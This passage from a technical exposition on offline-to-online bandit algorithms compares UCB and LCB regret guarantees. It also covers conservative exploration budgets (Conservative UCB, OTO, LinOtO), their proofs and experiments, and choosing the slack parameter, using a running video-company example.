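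Sentenac and colleagues show that when all the logged records are on one arm, UCB's worst-case regret against the logging policy is at least √(KT)/10 for any horizon T up to Km. The same bound holds for T up to m when half of the arms share the records equally and the others have none.

### Even logs and logs on one arm

The tables below compare the rules' worst-case guarantees, according to Sentenac and colleagues, for 20 arms and 2,000 records. The values leave out constants and logarithms and are capped at 1 per round. They show how the guarantees grow but don't predict actual losses.

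With 100 records on each arm, the guarantees are the same against the best arm and against the logging policy:

| Horizon | UCB | LCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(K/m) = 0.10 | √(K/m) = 0.10 |
| m = 2,000 | √(Km) = 200 | √(Km) = 200 |
| 200,000 | √(KT) = 2,000 | T√(K/m) = 20,000 |

When the log contains equal counts for every arm, both rules start with the same arm. UCB then corrects its mistakes as new results come in, whereas LCB repeats its first choice. At T = m, the learner has as many new records as old ones, and from then on UCB's guarantee is better. Even at short horizons, LCB's guarantee is no better than UCB's.

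With all 2,000 records on one arm, the choice of comparison matters a great deal:

| Horizon | UCB, against the best arm | LCB, against the best arm | UCB, against the logging policy | LCB, against the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/√m = 0.022 |
| m = 2,000 | √(KT) = 200 | T = 2,000 | √(KT) = 200 | T/√m = 45 |
| Km = 40,000 | 894 | 40,000 | 894 | 894 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 4,472 |

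UCB has the better guarantee against the best arm once √(KT) is less than T, which happens after K = 20 rounds. It has the better guarantee against the logging policy once √(KT) is less than T/√m, which takes Km rounds, or about 40,000. The company's choice of baseline therefore changes the number of rounds needed by a factor of m, the size of the log.

The estimate of 40,000 ignores constants and logarithms, which could change it considerably. It also comes from comparing guarantees rather than actual regret. When all the records come from one arm, LCB continues the logging policy, so its regret against that policy is zero at every horizon, and UCB's worst-case regret can never be lower. Even so, LCB's general guarantee, Tβ, stops being the smaller of the two bounds at Km rounds.

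The horizon at which UCB actually collects more reward depends on the arms. Suppose the recorded arm has a mean reward of 0.50, 18 of the others have means of 0.25, and the last has a mean of 0.75. If we ignore noise and set δ = 1/T², UCB's total reward overtakes LCB's at a horizon of about 670 rounds. If the last arm's mean is 0.55 instead, this takes about 10,300 rounds, because a gain of 0.05 per round has to make up for the reward lost testing the 18 bad arms. If no arm has a mean above 0.50, UCB never overtakes LCB. Both kinds of regret give the same ranking of the two rules on each of these problems. The company can't calculate the crossing point in advance because it depends on the means of arms it has never tried.

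Sentenac and colleagues conclude that, by both measures, UCB is preferable when T is much larger than m or the log is even, and LCB is preferable when the horizon is short and the log is uneven. However, at T = 1 the two rules have the same worst-case rate against the best arm, and LCB is better only against the logging policy. In the example with all the records on one arm, UCB already has the better guarantee against the best arm at 100 rounds, although the log is 20 times as long as the horizon. LCB is the safer choice there only for a company that cares more about matching its current results than about missing a better arm.

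### Where the bounds don't match

The upper and lower bounds for both rules agree up to constants and logarithms when regret is measured against the best arm, but large gaps remain when it is measured against the logging policy. In the latter case, the general lower bound on UCB's regret is zero for an even log, while the upper bound is √(KT). The lower bound also shrinks towards zero for any log as T becomes much larger than m. Sentenac and colleagues leave finding matching bounds for all logs and horizons as an open problem.

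The stated lower bound for LCB is 0.15T√m_2/m, where m_2 is the second-largest number of records. With 100 records on each of 20 arms, √m_2/m is 0.005, a twentieth of the corresponding term in the upper bound. The proof of the lower bound is also flawed, because it counts the cases in which LCB misses a better arm but leaves out those in which LCB picks that arm and beats the logging policy. If two arms have equally many records and the noise is normal, LCB picks the better arm at least half the time, and the logging policy plays it exactly half the time. LCB's expected regret against the logging policy is then never positive, which contradicts the lower bound.

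LCB can still have linear regret against the logging policy when the log is uneven, as the videos with fixed scores of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.94 show. Raising the scores of the second and third videos as far as possible without changing LCB's choice makes LCB lose β/2 − ε_1 per round, where ε_1 is the radius of the most recorded arm. For the company's log, this loss is about 0.018, a tenth of β, so even in this small example the worst case is known only to within a factor of about ten.

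## Switching between the rules with an exploration budget

The company can't calculate in advance when UCB will overtake LCB, but it can limit how much reward it risks by exploring. An exploration budget is a running estimate of how much reward the learner can risk. While the budget is positive, the learner follows UCB. Otherwise, it makes a safe choice.

### Conservative bandits

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager whose website earns steady revenue with its current content. The manager suspects that other content would earn more, but the company needs cash, so its total revenue must never fall more than 10 percent below what the current content would have earned by then. UCB alone would break this limit because it experiments heavily at the start.

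Let μ_safe be the mean reward of the current content (the safe arm), and let the budget slack α be the share of reward that the company can give up. After every round t, the true means of the arms played must add up to at least (1 − α)tμ_safe. Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, first finds the arm that UCB would play. It then adds up the lower confidence bounds of that arm and of the arms it played in all earlier rounds, counting the safe arm at its known mean. If the total meets the requirement, it plays UCB's arm; otherwise it plays the safe arm.

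Suppose μ_safe is 0.60 and α is 0.1, so the company needs an average of 0.54 per round. Each round with the current content adds 0.06 to the surplus. New content without any records has a lower bound of 0, so a trial could reduce the surplus by 0.54, which takes nine rounds of the current content to build up. The first trial therefore comes in round 10 and the second in round 20. This schedule tests the new content on 10 percent of the traffic, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies. Unlike a fixed test, Conservative UCB runs more trials once the new content's lower bound rises above 0. If that bound passes 0.54, further trials no longer need a surplus.

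A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the safe arm until the savings cover UCB's worst-case regret, then runs UCB without further checks. Its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ_safe) times UCB's, whereas Conservative UCB adds only about K/(αμ_safe) to UCB's. With ten new arms, 100,000 rounds and the values above, the worst-case regret is about 17,000 for BudgetFirst and 1,170 for Conservative UCB, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm meeting the requirement has worst-case regret of at least order K/(αμ_safe).

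That limit holds even if the company checks the total only once, after the last round. But in simulations by Wu and colleagues, an algorithm that had to meet the requirement only at the end had a significant advantage over one checked in every round, because it could explore from the start.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and replaced the safe arm with a safe policy. Its safety test uses the single set of plausible weights that makes the learner's whole record of exploration look worst. This is less strict than giving each past action its own worst weights, because weights that make one action look bad may make another look good. The extra regret from being conservative stays below a constant regardless of the horizon, whereas the bound of Wu and colleagues has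 a logarithmic factor that grows with the horizon. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that simple changes to the safety test and to the choice of arm can improve performance significantly.

These methods need a safe arm to start from. If the company doesn't know the safe arm's mean, Wu and colleagues estimate it from results and use its upper confidence bound to set the requirement. They also suggest falling back on the arm with the highest lower confidence bound instead of a fixed safe arm. This works at least as well in each round, although they argue that it improves regret by at most a constant factor.

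### OTO's budget

Sentenac and colleagues build their algorithm, OTO (for offline-to-online), on the same idea, with LCB's choice as the safe option. OTO's target comes from the log. Let base be the highest lower confidence bound at the start, and let β be the earlier bound on LCB's loss per round against the logging policy. The safe level is

γ = base − αβ,

where the slack α is any number from 0 upwards. In conservative bandits the slack is a share of the safe arm's reward, but here it is a multiple of β, which depends on how well the log pins down the logging policy's average reward. Setting the target by a lower bound makes it easier to meet than an estimate or an upper bound would, so OTO can explore earlier.

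In each round t, OTO finds UCB's arm, U, and LCB's arm, L. Let u_i be the number of earlier rounds in which OTO played arm i because UCB chose it, and let s be the number of earlier rounds in which it followed LCB. Write low_i for the highest lower bound that arm i has had so far. The budget for a known horizon T is

B(t) = u_1(low_1 − γ) + … + u_K(low_K − γ)

+ (low_U − γ)

+ (s + T − t)αβ.

If B(t) is positive, OTO plays U. Otherwise it plays L.

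The first line is the least that past exploration can have earned relative to the safe level, given the current confidence bounds. It is usually negative early on and rises as results narrow the bounds. The second line is the corresponding minimum for the exploratory play that OTO is considering. The third line adds αβ for each past LCB round, because LCB's arm has a lower bound of at least base, which is αβ above γ. It also counts the T − t remaining rounds, as if OTO will follow LCB in all of them.

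The formula becomes simpler after replacing γ with base − αβ. The earlier rounds number t − 1, so the αβ terms add up to exactly T of them, and

B(t) = Tαβ − [ u_1(base − low_1) + … + u_K(base − low_K) + (base − low_U) ].

OTO thus has a fixed allowance of Tαβ for the whole run. The expression in brackets is the most that exploration could have lost relative to base, including the play under consideration. OTO explores as long as this worst-case loss is below the allowance.

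### The first round with the company's log

For the video company's log, with 400, 25 and 4 records and averages of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, β is 0.180 at δ = 0.05, and the highest lower bound is the first video's, 0.528. With α = 0.2, αβ is 0.036 and γ is 0.492. UCB's choice is the third video, whose lower bound is −0.215. In the first round the budget is therefore

B(1) = (−0.215 − 0.492) + (T − 1) · 0.036 = −0.708 + 0.036(T − 1).

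At T = 20, this is −0.708 + 0.684 = −0.024, so OTO follows LCB and shows the first video. At T = 21, it is −0.708 + 0.720 = 0.012, so OTO follows UCB and shows the third video. The allowance form gives the same answer, because 0.036T first exceeds the possible loss from one showing, 0.528 + 0.215 = 0.744, at T = 21.

These figures use the narrow confidence radius, for rewards between 0 and 1, which also fits the printed β. The proofs by Sentenac and colleagues don't make clear which radius they use, because their expression √(2 log(K/δ)/n), for n records, could be either two narrow radii or one wide radius, for normal noise. Using the wide radius requires doubling β as well, and the switch to UCB then comes at T = 20. Using the wide radius with the printed β would put the switch at T = 39 and invalidate the proof.

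Raising negative lower bounds to 0, as Wu and colleagues do, matters more in this example. A video can't score below 0, so the company could raise the third video's lower bound from −0.215 to 0. OTO would then start with UCB at any horizon of 15 or more.

### Exploration comes first when the horizon is known

Sentenac and colleagues recommend LCB for runs with a short horizon T and a gradual move towards UCB for runs with a larger T. Within a single run, OTO with a known horizon explores first, if it explores at all, because its whole exploration budget is available in round 1. It falls back on LCB if the budget runs out. Conservative UCB and LinOtO, the algorithm for linear rewards by Chandak and colleagues, make safe choices first and explore later, because neither budget includes credit for future safe rounds.

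To see this in the example, suppose each video always scores exactly its logged average, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 throughout. OTO then behaves as follows:

| Horizon | Rounds following UCB | Later rounds following LCB | Total score | Total score of LCB alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 21 | 1 | 20 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 86 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
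| 137 | 37 | 100 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| 138 | 138 | 0 | 93.2 | 82.8 |

With 100 rounds, OTO shows the third video six times and the second video eight times. Showing the third again would bring the worst-case loss to 3.99, more than the allowance of 3.60, so OTO returns to the first video.

It then stays there until the end. An LCB round adds nothing to the allowance, because OTO counted that round in advance. In the first form of the budget, s goes up by one and T − t goes down by one. The budget can recover only if LCB plays an arm that OTO has also explored, so that that arm's lower bound improves the first line, or if UCB's choice changes, and neither happens here.

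The jump between 137 and 138 rounds comes from the second video, the best of the three. After 28 exploratory showings its lower bound is 0.503, still below base. About 17 more showings would bring the bound above 0.528, after which each showing would reduce the worst-case loss instead of adding to it. With 137 rounds the allowance runs out just before OTO reaches that point, while with 138 it lasts and OTO follows UCB to the end. Random scores would blur this boundary, but for the same reason a small change in T or α can still decide whether a particular run finds the better video.

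Sentenac and colleagues also tried a budget that credits each LCB round with the actual rise in its arm's lower bound instead of a fixed αβ. In simulations, this made the learner explore again towards the end of the horizon, when little time was left to use the results.

### When the horizon is unknown

If the company doesn't know how long the program will run, OTO uses a provisional horizon in place of T. This horizon starts at 2 and doubles whenever the number of rounds passes it, so it becomes 4 in round 3, 8 in round 5 and 16 in round 9. Each doubling also doubles the allowance, which may start a new phase of exploration.

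In the example with constant scores, a provisional horizon of 16 is too short for even one trial. When the horizon rises to 32 in round 17, OTO shows the third video once and then returns to the first. It explores again in rounds 33 to 35, after the horizon rises to 64, and in rounds 65 to 89, after it rises to 128. From round 129, with a provisional horizon of 256, it follows UCB permanently. OTO thus moves from safe choices to exploration, much as the misleading timetable suggests, but it returns to safe choices between the early periods of exploration.

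A company that knew it had 200 rounds could have avoided this wait by following UCB from the start. Because OTO isn't given the number of rounds, it chooses the first video in 99 of the first 128.

Doubling is a way to adapt an algorithm to an unknown horizon. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace it to work from 1995. The usual version restarts the algorithm at every doubling and discards what it has learned. Besson and Kaufmann show that this preserves regret bounds of order √T, with a bound about 3.4 times as large, but turns regret of order log T into at least order (log T)². Each restart adds about log T regret, and the number of restarts also grows like log T. OTO doubles only the number in its budget and keeps all its records, so UCB doesn't have to rule out the same bad arms again.

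The failure probability δ also needs adjusting, because it is often set to 1/T², which depends on the horizon T. Sentenac and colleagues instead use δ_0/t² in round t, for some starting value δ_0. These values add up to at most 1.65δ_0 however long the run lasts. β keeps its initial value, since it describes what can be learned about the logging policy from the log alone.

### The guarantee against the logging policy

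For a known horizon, OTO's regret against the logging policy satisfies

R_log(T) ≤ T(1 + α)β

with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ. LCB's bound is Tβ, so the budget adds the allowance, Tαβ, and nothing else. The probability is useless at δ = 0.05 once T reaches 10, so the example shows how the budget works but carries no guarantee. With δ = 1/T², the probability is at least 1 − 2/T. This widens every radius and raises β in the same proportion, so it hardly affects the first move, which switches to UCB at 20 rounds instead of 21.

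The proof tracks the allowance minus the worst-case loss from OTO's exploration so far. This amount starts at Tαβ, which is positive. Before each exploratory play, the test checks that the amount will stay positive even if the arm is as bad as its lower bound allows. The result of the play can't increase the worst-case loss, because OTO keeps the highest lower bound each arm has had. An LCB round can change that loss only by raising a lower bound, which reduces it. So the amount is still positive after round T.

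True means lie above their lower bounds, so exploration has lowered the total by less than Tαβ relative to base. In every LCB round, the arm's mean is at least base. The total over T rounds is therefore at least T(base − αβ), or Tγ. The earlier proof for LCB shows that base is at least μ_0 − β, which gives the bound. The company can promise an average score of at least the safe level γ over the whole run, as long as the confidence bounds hold. This level is 0.528 with LCB and 0.492 with OTO at α = 0.2.

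The published theorem states the bound for every round t up to T, with t in place of T. This is wrong for a known horizon, because OTO may use the whole run's allowance in the first few rounds. Suppose T = 21 and the third video's true mean is 0.10. OTO shows that video first and loses about 0.50 against the logging policy, although the stated bound for one round is 0.216. The proof supports a bound of tβ + Tαβ after t rounds. A company that must stay solvent throughout the run, like the manager in Wu and colleagues' story, would need a different budget.

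The version for an unknown horizon is better in this respect. After any number of rounds t, its provisional horizon is at most 2t, so its regret against the logging policy is at most t(1 + 2α)β.

### The guarantee against the best arm

OTO's regret against the best arm satisfies, with the same probability,

R(T) ≤ Σ Δ_i · max(0, 4 log(K/δ)/Δ_i² − m_i) + 12K log(K/δ)/(αβ) + K,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The first term has the same form as the regret bound for warm-started UCB, with a 4 where the proof needs only a 2. Sentenac and colleagues also give a worst-case version, in which UCB's worst-case bound replaces the first term. In both versions the second term is the price of the budget, and it depends on the horizon only through logarithms.

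This extra regret comes from the rounds in which OTO follows LCB although UCB would have chosen the best arm. To bound their number, consider the last such round. The budget was not positive, so the credit from earlier LCB rounds, sαβ, exceeded the possible shortfall of all exploration relative to γ by at most a small term for the next play. It remains to show that exploration can't create a large shortfall.

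Let g be μ* − γ, the distance from the safe level to the best mean. If an arm's gap Δ_i is at least g/2, UCB stops playing it after about 2 log(K/δ)/Δ_i² records. Its shortfall is at most about 4 log(K/δ)/Δ_i, which is no more than 8 log(K/δ)/g. An arm with a smaller gap has a mean above γ by at least g/2. UCB may play it very often, but its lower bound eventually rises above γ, and the shortfall never exceeds log(K/δ)/g.

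So all K arms together can create a shortfall of about 8K log(K/δ)/g, and the number of LCB rounds is at most that shortfall divided by αβ. Each LCB round loses at most g against the best arm, because LCB's arm has a mean of at least γ. Multiplying the number of rounds by the loss per round cancels g and bounds the total loss in these rounds by about 8K log(K/δ)/(αβ). Smaller terms and rounding raise the constant from 8 to 12.

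The division by αβ reflects how slowly OTO builds up its exploration budget. If the safe level is far below the best mean, each LCB round loses more, but exploration produces a smaller shortfall, and the two effects offset each other.

For a company with realistic horizons, the constant is so large that this guarantee barely limits the regret. With the video log, α = 0.2, δ = 1/T² and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 8,900, while the largest possible regret is 10,000. In the example with constant scores, OTO no longer used LCB at all from 138 rounds on. The theorem is better evidence for how the regret changes with α and the log than for how large the regret is.

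### What α trades

At α = 0 the allowance is zero, and OTO plays the same arm as LCB in every round. A larger α lets it explore at shorter horizons but lowers the average score it can guarantee. For the company's log, OTO starts with UCB when T is greater than 4.13/α:

| α | Shortest horizon that starts with UCB | Guaranteed average score, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.528 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 0.510 |
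| 0.2 | 21 | 0.492 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.372 (empty) |

At α = 5, OTO would show the third video even if the company had only one slot to fill. With a large α, OTO therefore has the same drawback as UCB for a single decision.

If all m records come from one arm, for example, OTO's regret is at most √(KT) + K√m/α against the best arm and (1 + α)T/√m against the logging policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret against the logging policy also can't exceed regret against the best arm. The next table gives the resulting guarantees for the earlier case of 20 arms and 2,000 records, with α = 1 and α = √K ≈ 4.5, again capped at 1 per round.

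| Horizon | Best arm, α = 1 | Best arm, α = √K | Logging policy, α = 1 | Logging policy, α = √K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| m = 2,000 | 1,094 | 400 | 89 | 245 |
| Km = 40,000 | 1,789 | 1,094 | 1,789 | 1,094 |
| 200,000 | 2,894 | 2,200 | 2,894 | 2,200 |

At 2,000 rounds, LCB's regret bounds are 2,000 against the best arm and 45 against the logging policy, while UCB's are 200 against both. With α = 1, OTO's bound stays within a factor of two of LCB's against the logging policy and is roughly half of LCB's against the best arm. With α = √K, OTO's bound stays within a factor of two of UCB's against the best arm but is slightly worse than UCB's against the logging policy. The larger α still improves on UCB against the logging policy at very short horizons. For a single round, OTO's bound is 0.12 and UCB's is 1.

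Values of α below 1 look unattractive by these formulas. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the bound against the logging policy from 2Tβ to 1.1Tβ, less than a factor of two, but makes the added regret in the bound against the best arm ten times as large. These are worst-case bounds with loose constants, so a smaller α may still do better in practice.

The compromise is smaller when the log covers the arms evenly. The added regret is then about √(Km)/α, so setting α = 1 at most doubles UCB's regret rate of √(KT) when the horizon is at least m.

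No algorithm can eliminate the trade-off. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies algorithms designed to have unusually low regret against one arm, such as a company's existing strategy. If an algorithm's worst-case regret against that arm is B, its worst-case regret against some other arm must be at least of order KT/B. With 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, treating all arms equally gives a worst-case regret of about 447 against each, ignoring constants. Reducing this to 100 for one arm raises it to at least about 2,000 for some other arm.

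Lattimore's learner has no logged data, but records of the favored arm alone would not help it, because that arm has the same mean in all the problems his proof compares. The result therefore applies to a log with all its records on one arm, where OTO's B is (1 + α)T/√m. The unavoidable regret against some other arm is then of order K√m/(1 + α), and OTO's added regret is K√m/α. For α of 1 or more, these differ by at most a factor of two, so apart from constants and logarithms OTO adds little more regret than it must.

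By the same formula, a hundred times as many records of the one logged arm make β ten times smaller. OTO's guarantee of matching the logging policy becomes ten times as strict, and its added regret against the best arm becomes ten times as large. The extra records contain no information about the other arms, but at the same α they make OTO much slower to try them. A company that wants to keep exploring as much as before has to raise α tenfold.

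## Tests of budget switching, and its extension to linear rewards

OTO's regret bounds have such large constants that experiments are better evidence of how it performs on problems of ordinary size. Sentenac and colleagues tested it on simulated bandits and on data from an advertising company.

### Twenty simulated arms

The two simulated problems each have 20 arms with rewards of 0 or 1. The log has 200 records for each of ten arms and none for the other ten. In the first problem, every recorded arm has a mean of 0.50 and every unrecorded arm a mean of 0.25, so no arm beats the logging policy. The second problem is the same except that one unrecorded arm has a mean of 0.75. Sentenac and colleagues ran LCB, UCB and OTO 200 times on each problem, for 200 and for 2,000 rounds, with δ = 1/T² and α = 0.2.

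LCB plays only the recorded arms here, so its expected regret against the best arm is easy to calculate. A calculation that ignores noise gives a rough estimate of UCB's regret. The last two columns of the table give the experimental results.

| Best arm | Rounds | LCB's regret | UCB's regret (rough) | Winner | What OTO did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 200 | 0 | 50 | LCB | UCB, then LCB |
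| Recorded | 2,000 | 0 | 130 | LCB | UCB, then LCB |
| Unrecorded | 200 | 50 | 52 | LCB | UCB, then LCB |
| Unrecorded | 2,000 | 500 | 125 | UCB | UCB throughout |

In the third row, UCB found the better arm but pulled the nine bad arms in about half of the 200 rounds. When OTO switched between LCB and UCB, its regret was between theirs. In the last row, its regret matched UCB's, so the budget did not increase it.

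OTO's budget formula explains the difference between the two long runs. At T = 2,000 the allowance for exploration, Tαβ, is about 171. If the unrecorded arms are all bad, the worst-case loss from exploring them exceeds this after roughly 240 rounds. By then OTO has lost about 60, less than half of UCB's eventual loss. If one unrecorded arm has a mean of 0.75, its lower bound soon rises enough to offset the loss from trying the others, and the worst-case loss peaks at about 100, within the allowance.

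The gain per round is at least 0.25 in both problems, which is easy to detect. If the good unrecorded arm had a mean of 0.55 instead, then by the same calculation OTO would run out of allowance after about 360 rounds and go back to a recorded arm for the rest of the run. Its regret would be about 155, compared with 100 for LCB and 185 for UCB, because it would incur most of the regret of searching but stop before it could use the result.

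For an unknown horizon, Sentenac and colleagues raised α to 0.6, because this made OTO behave much as it had with a known horizon. It explored briefly after each doubling of its provisional horizon. On the problem with the good unrecorded arm, it ended up following UCB but lost some reward by returning to LCB in the early phases. They expect some such loss even for very large α, but it must disappear once αβ exceeds the largest possible loss in a single trial, because the budget then never runs out and OTO is identical to UCB.

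### The bounds at this size

The bound on OTO's regret against the best arm is UCB's bound plus an extra term for the budget, 12K log(K/δ)/(αβ). For the simulated problems at T = 2,000, log(K/δ) is 18.2 and β is 0.427, so the extra term is

12 · 20 · 18.2 / (0.2 · 0.427) ≈ 51,000.

A learner can't lose more than 2,000 in 2,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. Raising α to 1 lowers the term to about 10,200, which is still five times too large to be informative. With α = 0.2, the term doesn't fall below the number of rounds until T reaches about 60,000.

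The guarantee against the logging policy is no more useful here. It allows a loss of T(1 + α)β, or 1,024, while the logging policy earns only 1,000 on average. The safe level γ is typically about 0.26, hardly above the mean of the worst arms. Since the theorem allows almost any result at this size, the evidence that OTO performs well comes from the experiments.

The qualitative predictions agree with the tests. LCB won when the log contained the best arm or the horizon was short, and UCB won when the best arm was missing and the horizon was long enough to find it. But Sentenac and colleagues chose the two problems to show this contrast, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on problems chosen for another purpose.

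### Choosing between click models

The advertising test uses Avazu's mobile advertising records, the same data used earlier to show how badly a biased log can distort the ranking of prediction models. Each arm is a model that predicts clicks. In every round, the chosen model picks one of ten advertisements, and the reward is 1 if the user clicked on it. Sentenac and colleagues recorded each model's result for 300,000 such events in a table, then drew rows at random to generate rewards.

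The log consists of 30,000 choices by the old model. Since no other arm has any records, LCB keeps the old model. UCB and OTO have to learn about the six alternatives by using them. In one setting, five alternatives are models trained on the biased log, and the sixth is a better model trained on a fair sample, as the old model was. In the other, all six are trained on the biased log and are worse than the old model. The horizons are 3,000 and 300,000 rounds, again with 200 runs each.

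When a better model was available, LCB beat UCB over 3,000 rounds but lost to it over 300,000. OTO came close to the winner both times. When the old model was best, LCB won at both horizons, though UCB came closer over the longer one. OTO did almost as well as the better of LCB and UCB at α = 0.3 and α = 1. At α = 0 it matched LCB, as it must, and at α = 5 it behaved more like UCB.

Sentenac and colleagues also tested the simplest alternative to a bandit algorithm, picking the model with the lowest prediction error on held-back data from the log. This model did worse than LCB, UCB and OTO in both settings and at both horizons. It was the most accurate of the six models trained on biased data, but ranking by prediction error on the log wrongly placed it above the old model and the better alternative.

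The bandit algorithms avoid this mistake because they evaluate a model only by clicks on advertisements that the model itself selected. The drawback is that they don't use any information the log might contain about the new models, for example from cases where a new model would have made the same choice as the old one.

This test is more realistic than the simulation, but it draws at random from a fixed table, so it leaves out any change in users or advertisements over time. The old model was also trained on a fair sample, which makes it unusually hard to beat. Sentenac and colleagues acknowledge that a company wouldn't normally have such a sample.

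### Linear rewards

OTO learns about each arm separately, so its regret grows with the number of arms. The video company might have thousands of videos, many sharing a presenter, a length or a style of music. Chandak and colleagues adapt the budget to this case with an algorithm called LinOtO. It describes each arm by a list of d features, a, and models the arm's mean reward as a weighted sum of them, θ·a, with the same unknown weights θ for all arms.

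LinOtO estimates the weights by least squares from old and new records together. To measure uncertainty, it adds up the matrices aaᵀ over all records to get a d × d matrix V. The width of an arm is

w(a) = √(aᵀ V⁻¹ a).

It is small if the records contain many arms that point in a similar direction to a. If each arm had its own separate feature, w(a) would be 1/√m_i, as in the ordinary bandit. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in well-recorded directions and long in the others. An arm's highest and lowest mean rewards within this ellipsoid are its estimated reward plus or minus r·w(a). The factor r starts at

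r = √( 8d log 6 + 8 log(2/δ) )

and grows slowly as new results come in.

The next step bounds how far LCB's first choice can fall below the logging policy. The highest lower bound is at least the average lower bound over the log, as in the ordinary bandit. The average of w(a)² over the log is exactly d/m, whichever arms the log contains, so the average width is at most √(d/m). Chandak and colleagues conclude that LCB's choice loses at most 2S per round against the logging policy, where S = r√(d/m) does not depend on the number of arms.

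As in OTO's budget, base is the highest lower bound at the start, low(a) is the highest that arm a has had so far, and U is UCB's current choice. The safe level is base − αS. If A_s is the arm played in round s, the budget in round t is

B(t) = low(A_1) + … + low(A_(t−1)) + low(U) − t(base − αS).

LinOtO follows UCB when its budget B(t) is positive and LCB otherwise. The budget includes no credit for future safe rounds, so LinOtO starts with LCB unless the lower bound of UCB's choice is within αS of the highest lower bound.

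This makes the guarantee against the logging policy hold throughout the run, because after every round t the lower bounds of the arms played so far add up to at least t times the safe level. Chandak and colleagues do not mention this advantage over OTO with a known horizon, whose guarantee does not hold throughout. The horizon is also absent from the budget and the confidence bounds. For an unknown horizon, Chandak and colleagues suggest restarting the algorithm at doubled horizons and keeping only the logged data, but with a fixed δ, LinOtO can keep running without restarts.

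The regret against the logging policy follows in one line. If the confidence bounds hold, the true means add up to at least T(base − αS), and base is at least μ_0 − 2S, so

R_log(T) ≤ (2 + α)ST.

The published proof is longer and gives twice this amount. Either way, the loss per round shrinks as 1/√m, the same rate as LCB's.

Against the best arm, the bound is of order

d√T + d^2.5 · w(best) / ( αS(g + αS) ),

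leaving out constants and logarithms. Here w(best) is the best arm's width in the log alone, and g is the gap between the best arm and LCB's first choice. The first term is the usual rate for UCB with linear rewards, and a log with good coverage of all directions can lower it. The second is the cost of the LCB rounds, and it doesn't grow with T except through logarithms. Since a longer log makes S smaller, it can raise this cost at a fixed α, as in OTO.

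### Simulations with linear rewards

Chandak and colleagues tested LinOtO with 100 arms in 20 dimensions. They drew the arms and weights at random from all directions and set α to 0.0001. The standard log had 100 records, spread evenly over ten arms that did not include the best one. Ten arms cover at most ten of the 20 dimensions, so this log contained no information about the rest. They compared LinOtO with LCB, a UCB rule that also used the log, and random choice, averaging over five runs.

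At first, LinOtO's regret stayed close to LCB's. Over 8,000 rounds, LinOtO explored enough for its regret to level off like UCB's, while LCB's kept growing linearly. When the log did include the best arm, LCB had almost no regret, and LinOtO and UCB had a little before settling on that arm. This is the pattern the budget should produce. However, there were only five runs, and all the problems came from the same random design.

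The budget doesn't depend directly on the horizon, so unless δ changed with T, the tests at horizons of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 rounds also amount to the same algorithm stopped at different times.

Another comparison varied the size of a log that lacked the best arm. LinOtO came closer to UCB with 1,000 records than with 100, which Chandak and colleagues present as consistent with their theory. But they also raised α to 0.01 for the longer log. S falls by a factor of only about three between 100 and 1,000 records, so the slack αS became about 30 times as large. The larger slack alone could explain the improvement.

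The bounds are too loose to be informative in these tests, as they were for OTO. At δ = 0.05, r is 17.8 and S is about 8 for 100 records. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of 16 per round against the logging policy, although no two arms in this simulation can differ by more than 2. Reducing the allowed loss below 2 would require more than 6,300 records, and the longest log had 1,000.

Even with such a large S, α = 0.0001 makes the guaranteed αS only 0.0008 per round. LinOtO still explored because most of its budget comes from the rise in an arm's lower bound as the arm is played. An arm with ten records in the standard log starts with a lower bound 5.6 below its estimated mean. If LCB plays it 100 times, that distance shrinks to about 2.0. LinOtO then credits each of those 100 rounds with a rise of about 3.6, thousands of times αS. The same kind of credit made OTO explore too late when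 the horizon was known. LinOtO has no fixed horizon, so late exploration is expected.

Chandak and colleagues name two main limitations. Their theory doesn't cover logs from people or programs that reacted to earlier results, and the guarantee against the logging policy depends on the total number of records, not on how well they cover particular arms. They leave nonlinear rewards and changes between old and new data to later work.

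### Setting the slack

Sentenac and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.1 and 1, and Chandak and colleagues used 0.0001 and 0.01. These values aren't comparable, because α multiplies β in one algorithm and S in the other. The slack was about 0.085 reward per round in OTO's long simulation and 0.0008 in LinOtO's standard test. Chandak and colleagues plot LinOtO's final regret for values of α from 0.0001 to 1, but leave a method for choosing α to future work.

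The log doesn't show which α is best. The two simulated problems used to test OTO differ only in an arm that has no records, so they produce the same kinds of logs. But in runs of 2,000 rounds, the best α for one problem is 0, which reduces OTO to LCB and results in no regret, while the other problem needs an α large enough for OTO to reach the good arm.

One solution is to choose the slack based on how much risk is acceptable. If the video company is willing to lower its guaranteed average score by 0.036 to look for a better video, and β is 0.180, then α is 0.036/0.180, or 0.2. Setting α this way also raises it as the log gets longer, but it doesn't ensure that the exploration is worthwhile.

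### Learning a setting from related problems

A company that launches many products can learn from more than one log. *Offline-to-Online Hyperparameter Transfer for Stochastic Bandits* (Sharma and Suggala, 2025) studies how to use this experience to tune UCB. Its version of UCB adds a bonus of √(b log t / n_i) to the average reward of an arm played n_i times, and the task is to choose b. The best value depends on the problem, although standard theory recommends b = 1. Suppose there are two arms whose rewards are spread evenly over intervals of width 1 that don't overlap. One play of each arm shows which is better, so b should be 0.

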